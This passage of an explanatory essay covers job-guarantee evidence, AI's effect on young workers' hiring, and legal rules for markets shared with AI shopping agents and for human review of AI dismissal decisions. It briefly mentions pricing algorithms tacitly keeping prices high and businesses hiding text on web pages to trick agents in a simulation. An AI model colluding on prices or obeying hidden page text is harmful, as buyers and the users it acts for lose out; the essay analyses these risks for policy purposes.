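Austria began testing a job guarantee in October 2020 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Anyone there who had been out of work for more than nine months could have a job, and nobody lost benefits by declining one. The options included childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry in a new social enterprise, as well as subsidised jobs with ordinary employers (Kasy and Lehner, 2022). Participants designed some of the projects themselves.

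Kasy and Lehner (2025) found that the programme improved participants' finances and wellbeing but not their physical health. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, and other people's employment did not suffer. They had earlier found that participants felt better and more socially included even before their jobs began. Part of the benefit must therefore come from knowing that a job is waiting, since these participants did not yet have a new routine or new colleagues.

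This is encouraging evidence for paid care and civic work, but the programme served one small town in a country where most adults have ordinary jobs. If half of adults were in such programmes, the jobs might carry less status, and organisers might run short of useful work.

Korinek and Juelfs mention that governments could also create jobs by requiring companies to hire a certain number of people for each million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. Workers would then choose between employers partly by how pleasant the jobs were. But a company might find it cheaper to pay the penalty, which would raise revenue without creating jobs.

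Shorter hours would spread the remaining work among more people. The refugees' job took only about seven and a half hours a week, so a small amount of work may provide much of the psychological benefit. If that were true more widely, five people working one day each would gain more in total than one person working five days. Trials of a four-day week can't settle this, because the firms involved still need their staff and the staff still work most of the week.

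Schools and universities could prepare people for more than employment, such as running a local club, caring for relatives or studying a subject for its own sake. Students are a promising example of life without a job. In Paul and colleagues' meta-analysis, they scored only 0.18 standard deviations below employed people on the latent functions, while unemployed people scored 0.61 below. But Paul and colleagues point out that education gets some of its purpose from the careers it leads to. A student who expected no career might find it harder to keep going to lectures.

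### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Young Americans looking for their first jobs may already be adjusting to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%.

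Older workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI but did not dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not show the same decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

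Fortune reports that critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. Some blame higher interest rates or remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Others think the pandemic harmed young people's education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

| What the comparison holds constant | Shortfall for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
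|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates, at least as measured here, explain almost none of the gap. Education explains about half, and with all three factors held constant, the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that degrees teach, so education may be the route by which AI affects hiring rather than a rival explanation.

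The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to AI. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed the earlier boom, but the boom doesn't explain the other 17. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, which is early for AI to be the whole cause.

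The most serious doubt is about the size of the effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in a large national survey, where the estimate's margin of error included zero. The ADP sample has too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the whole country. AI probably explains some of the decline in hiring, but the national effect could be much smaller than 19%.

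Payroll records also don't show how the people who weren't hired are living. A 23-year-old who fails to get an office job may be studying for another degree, working in a restaurant or sitting at home, and Jahoda's theory predicts very different effects on her wellbeing in each case. Total employment in her age group fell by only about 2%, because jobs in less exposed occupations grew, so many people her age evidently found other work. Such work could give her structure and company now, but it may not give her the experience that senior office jobs require.

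### From individuals to a whole society

Evidence about individuals who stop working may not apply to a society where most people have stopped. When a lottery winner quits, most other people still work, pay taxes and can go on strike. If everyone quit, they would all lose the leverage this gives them. One winner's decision to quit also doesn't affect wages, whereas payments to a whole population could. The 1,000 recipients in OpenResearch's trial didn't find better jobs, but they were too few to make employers compete for staff, so the trial doesn't test Korinek and Juelfs's prediction that general payments would improve wages and conditions.

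People who know their payments will stop after three years have good reason to keep a job they would otherwise leave, and less reason to build a life around something else.

Some of the differences could make a society without work happier than the studies suggest. Unemployed people may feel ashamed partly because their neighbours have jobs, and few of their friends are free during the working day. If nobody had to work, both problems might fade, and children might grow up expecting to earn respect in other ways.

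Marienthal and the refugee camps are a reason not to rely on this. Joblessness was normal in both places, and people still suffered from it. But they were also poor, and the refugees had fled mass violence, so neither case shows how a prosperous community would cope. A closer test would give everyone in a town a good income for a generation, though it would still be imperfect because the town's children would grow up knowing that other towns needed workers.

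## What rules would markets shared with AI agents need?

People who lived on dividends or public payments would still buy things, and AI agents would probably do much of the shopping. Most of the law on sales, payments and dismissals assumes a person made each decision. That assumption can cause trouble even when an agent makes an ordinary mistake.

Suppose Nadia asks her AI agent to buy four dining chairs for up to $600. It finds a shop selling chairs at $120 each, but doesn't notice that they come in packs of ten. It orders four packs, so 40 chairs arrive with a bill for $4,800. The shop doesn't accept returns on bulk orders.

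### Who authorised the purchase?

Nadia's $600 limit is only an instruction in a chat unless her payment card enforces it. Signed mandates, like those in Google's payment protocol, can enforce more detailed conditions. Nadia could sign either an exact basket of goods or conditions for later purchases, such as "four chairs, at most $600". Only someone with her secret digital key can produce the signature, so a shop or bank can check that she approved those terms and that nobody has changed them since.

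Mandates work best when a buyer can express what she wants in numbers. If Nadia had signed "furnish the dining room for up to $5,000", the 40 chairs would have met her conditions. Hadfield and Koh note that developers are moving towards more general instructions, such as "go make $1 million", and that users may have no reliable way to control how an agent carries them out. Nadia could sign every basket herself, but then she would do much of the work the agent was supposed to save her.

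### Is the contract binding?

Nadia is probably bound unless the shop knew about her limit. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person has looked at its terms.

The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, gives her more protection. It binds a principal only to deals within the agent's actual authority, meaning what she permitted, or its apparent authority, meaning what the other side could reasonably believe she had permitted. A shop that had received a $600 mandate could hardly claim it thought she wanted to spend $4,800, but one that saw only a valid card would have a better case. A mandate therefore protects the buyer partly by showing the seller her limits.

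However, a court might decide that software is merely a tool, which would make the order Nadia's own. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that an AI agent isn't a person under the computer-hacking statute, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The court noted "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what agents do. It limited its ruling to hacking law, so nobody yet knows how courts will treat a purchase like Nadia's.

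Businesses can less easily deny responsibility for agents that deal with their customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### Who pays?

US law limits a cardholder's liability to $50 when another person uses the card without authority. This may not help Nadia, because she gave her agent the card details and the bank can argue that the purchase was hers.

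She might then try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but Hadfield and Koh explain why this is difficult. People and companies are rarely liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and even strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, has exceptions for unforeseeable behaviour. The developer could say it couldn't have anticipated one shop's packaging. The shop should pay if it hid text on its page to trick agents, as some businesses did in the Magentic Marketplace simulation, but its page was accurate.

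Economists often recommend putting the cost of a harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose mistakes like this happen once in 10,000 purchases and cost $4,000 each, or 40 cents per purchase on average. An extra check that prevents half of them would save 20 cents per purchase, so it is worth adding if it costs 5 cents. A developer that had to pay for the mistakes would add the check, but one that could leave the cost to its customers might not, because few shoppers can compare agents' error rates.

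But if developers paid for every bad purchase, users would have little reason to set sensible limits. The law could instead hold users responsible for bad purchases within the limits they signed, and the developer or payment company responsible for any excess. Nadia would then lose at most $600.

Insurance could spread these losses, but only if they don't all happen at once. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent can make the same mistake at the same time. They compare this to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when about $1 trillion of stock market value disappeared in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. In the example, an insurer covering a million purchases a day would expect about 100 mistakes, costing $400,000. If a faulty software update made 1% of purchases go wrong for one day, the insurer would owe $40 million. It could protect itself by capping its payouts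 or requiring developers to test updates on a few users first.

### Who can prove what happened?

Nadia has her chat, the shop has the order, and the developer has the record of what the agent read before it bought the chairs. She needs this record to show who caused the mistake, but the developer may be the company she wants to sue. A law could require developers to keep such records for a fixed period and give users a copy.

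The shop also needs to know whom to pursue if an agent doesn't pay. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity developed as trade spread beyond people who knew each other. In ancient Athens, for example, a man needed registered citizenship to own land or enforce a contract in court. American companies must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts.

No such system exists for AI agents. One option Hadfield and Koh describe is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company accountable for all its actions. This would give the shop somebody to sue, but it would also make people pay for behaviour they couldn't foresee. Another option is legal personhood, which would help an injured customer only if the agent had assets a court could seize.

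Registration could also let agents build reputations. A shop might refuse an agent with a history of cancelled orders, but the owner could escape that history by deleting the agent and registering a new one for free, unless the record were linked to the owner. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should lead to a permanent ban, and note that erasing old records can sometimes help, because otherwise everyone may choose the same few agents with long, favourable histories. Falsified records are a greater danger. In one model Hadfield and Koh cite, cooperation between long-lived participants always breaks down when they can manipulate their own records.

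For riskier work, Hadfield and Koh suggest a digital version of occupational licensing. An agent that handles legal cases or runs a power grid might need special training, or be allowed to operate only on platforms that monitor it. Licensing an agent that buys chairs probably wouldn't be worth the expense.

### When every buyer has an agent

Transaction costs are what people spend on finding a trading partner, agreeing on terms and making sure the other side keeps to them. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, predicts that AI agents will sharply reduce these costs but warns that easier communication can also cause congestion.

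Suppose each buyer asks three shops for a detailed quote and buys from one of them. If a quote costs a shop 20 cents to prepare, shops spend 60 cents on quotes for each sale. If every buyer's agent asks 50 shops instead, shops spend $10 a sale, and they will either raise their prices or stop replying. A small fee for each request would discourage agents from asking for quotes they don't need. Agents won't necessarily ask that many shops, since most agents in the Magentic Marketplace contacted only a few businesses.

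Searching more doesn't always lead to a better match. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI "clones" look for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population, but each represents its person slightly inaccurately. When a match depends on enough characteristics, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. This result is more relevant to choosing a business partner than to buying a simple product such as a chair.

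Sellers' agents can harm buyers by keeping prices high. Pricing algorithms have learned to do this in laboratory experiments without being told to collude, and research has found signs of it among German petrol stations. One explanation is that algorithms stop experimenting too soon. Suppose two shops' algorithms both charge $120, and each tries $110 in a week when sales happen to be poor. Both then avoid discounts, so the price stays at $120. The shops never communicated, so there is no evidence of the agreement that competition law usually requires.

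In one study that Hadfield and Koh cite, prices moved towards the competitive level when algorithms had to explore more. A regulator could require this, but shops profit from high prices, so it would need to inspect their software. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that a developer might sell competing shops AI agents that are good at keeping prices high together.

Agents can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a sale would create $100 in gains, and each owner tells her agent to refuse any share below $60. The demands add up to $120, so there is no sale. Human negotiators might give way because they want to finish, but owners can program agents to hold out as firmly as they like. Hadfield and Koh call this a possible race to the bottom.

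### A separate market for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest limiting how easily money and goods pass between markets of AI agents and the human economy. They call such a market a sandbox economy, and describe it as permeable if money and goods pass easily. They expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately design something else.

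For example, agents might trade computing time and data using special credits, which their owners could exchange for dollars up to a total of $1 million a day. A fraudulent agent that stole $50 million worth of credits could cash out only $1 million on the first day, which would give the market's operators time to notice the theft and cancel the rest.

The same limit would hurt honest users, who would need 50 days to withdraw $50 million they had earned. They would look for ways around it, perhaps by selling whole accounts to each other for dollars. The organisation that set the limit would also gain a lot of power. And separation can't prevent mistakes like Nadia's, because an agent that buys real chairs has to deal with the human economy.

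Tomašev and colleagues also discuss giving everyone's agent the same starting amount of currency to spend in auctions for shared resources. Equal budgets didn't produce equal results in Anthropic's Project Deal, where people with a stronger model got better prices. Auctions leave less room for haggling, but a stronger agent might still be better at judging what to bid for.

### Must a shop admit the buyer's agent?

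Some online shops are already trying to keep agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said the assistant was a security risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* in The Indian Express.

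A federal judge barred Perplexity's assistant, Comet, from Amazon's shop in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) attributes the outcome to where the software runs. Comet runs on the customer's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions but never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with Comet's help, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the federal law against hacking. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could expose customers to criminal liability. Civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject that interpretation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

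In September the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon to block Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's earlier opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice". But the ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit agents, and it leaves open claims under other laws. A court might also treat an agent differently if it connects to a shop from its developer's servers.

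Amazon has since relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, on 20 September. Customers who tried to use Muse saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the conditions the customers had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of Amazon's case but let its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

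Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. It also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

The complaint about identification is reasonable, since a shop can't check an agent's mandate if it doesn't know it is dealing with an agent. But agents that identify themselves are easier to block, and they may also get worse terms. In the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues, people made lower offers when they knew ChatGPT would decide. If the law required agents to identify themselves but gave them no right of access, large platforms could exclude every agent except their own.

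For Nadia, that would mean relying on an agent that worked for the shop. A law could instead require platforms to admit any registered agent that met the same security rules and traffic limits as the platform's own agent. Shops would lose some advertising income and might raise prices to recover it. Buyers would still gain if easier comparison lowered prices by more than that increase.

### Laws that require a human decision

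Nadia can choose whether to use an agent, but an employee usually has no say in whether her employer uses AI to judge her. Some laws therefore require human involvement in those judgments.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to recognise malfunctions, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The Act classes AI that firms use to hire, promote or dismiss people as high-risk, but not an ordinary shopping agent.

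These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and dismissal, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. The act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must confirm the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as work samples or interviews with witnesses. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe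 the data about the employee that the system used.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI system that examines timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. A reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the report to punish her.

The act is weaker than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. So an AI manager could still give someone the worst shifts until she quit. The act also doesn't define "primarily", but an employer that used an automated system must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system.

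A rule requiring the company to check the attendance record and send a notice would probably have changed little about the dismissal that Luna, the San Francisco shop agent, recommended. People at Andon Labs had already reviewed the recommendation, and the company could still have dismissed the worker after taking those steps.

The penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a careful review costs an employer $240 in staff time, and skipping it carries a 10% chance of a penalty. The expected penalty is $50, less than the cost of the review, so a firm that considered only the fine would skip the review. The risk of lawsuits by public prosecutors, who can seek punitive damages, may matter more.

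### Can a reviewer change the outcome?

A reviewer who doesn't notice the system's mistakes can't protect an employee from them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists could all see the scans and were free to disagree. A manager looking at a worker's productivity score may have much less evidence to go on.

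Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which the decision-makers who should go last are those with the highest ratio of how often they correct an existing error to how often they add a new one. The last decision-maker is usually a person now, but better AI could reverse the order. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which letting AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough worked almost as well as the best possible arrangement.

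Accuracy isn't the only reason for review, though. Suppose an AI system recommends dismissing 100 people, and ten of them don't deserve it. A reviewer saves four of those ten but also mistakenly keeps nine of the other 90. The review increases the number of wrong decisions from ten to 15 but reduces the number of unfair dismissals from ten to six. An employer might consider the review a failure, while a legislator who thinks an unfair dismissal is much worse than keeping a poor worker would consider it a success.

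Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether reviewers have any influence. If they approve 99% of recommendations, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the files. An inspector could test this by secretly adding clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers reject. Reviewers would also need enough time for each case and protection from punishment for disagreeing, since the employer pays them too.

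### Accountability, bargaining power or control

Accountability means that someone has to explain a decision and answer for the harm it causes. Bargaining power means that people can get better terms because the other side needs their agreement, and control means that they can change or prevent the decision. These rules differ in which of the three they mainly preserve:

| Rule | What it mainly preserves |
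|---|---|
| Registration and records | Accountability |
| Developer liability | Accountability, and an incentive to prevent mistakes |
| Signed mandate with an enforced limit | The buyer's control over the limit |
| Right to bring an agent to any shop | Buyers' bargaining power |
| Cap on withdrawals from an agent market | Control for whoever sets the cap |
| Required human reviewer | Accountability, and control if she can realistically refuse |

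Insurance doesn't fit in the table because it pays for losses without necessarily preserving any of the three.

California's new laws preserve some bargaining power too. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the dismissal law and a companion law on layoffs, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both over their costs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A union can explicitly waive the dismissal rules in a contract that protects workers against algorithmic discrimination, so unionized workers, unlike others, can demand something in return, such as higher pay.

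The layoff law requires large employers to disclose which jobs they are automating, and with what kind of technology, in the notices they already have to send 60 days before mass layoffs. Workers could use that time to organise, but the law doesn't let them stop the layoffs.

Nadia's spending limit gives her more control than many reviewers would have, even though nobody reviews the purchase. She sets the limit before the agent starts, and the payment system refuses anything above it. A reviewer who sees hundreds of finished recommendations a day has to find a reason to object to each one she wants to block. Spending limits work because money is easy to count, but no similar limit can determine whether somebody deserves to lose her job.
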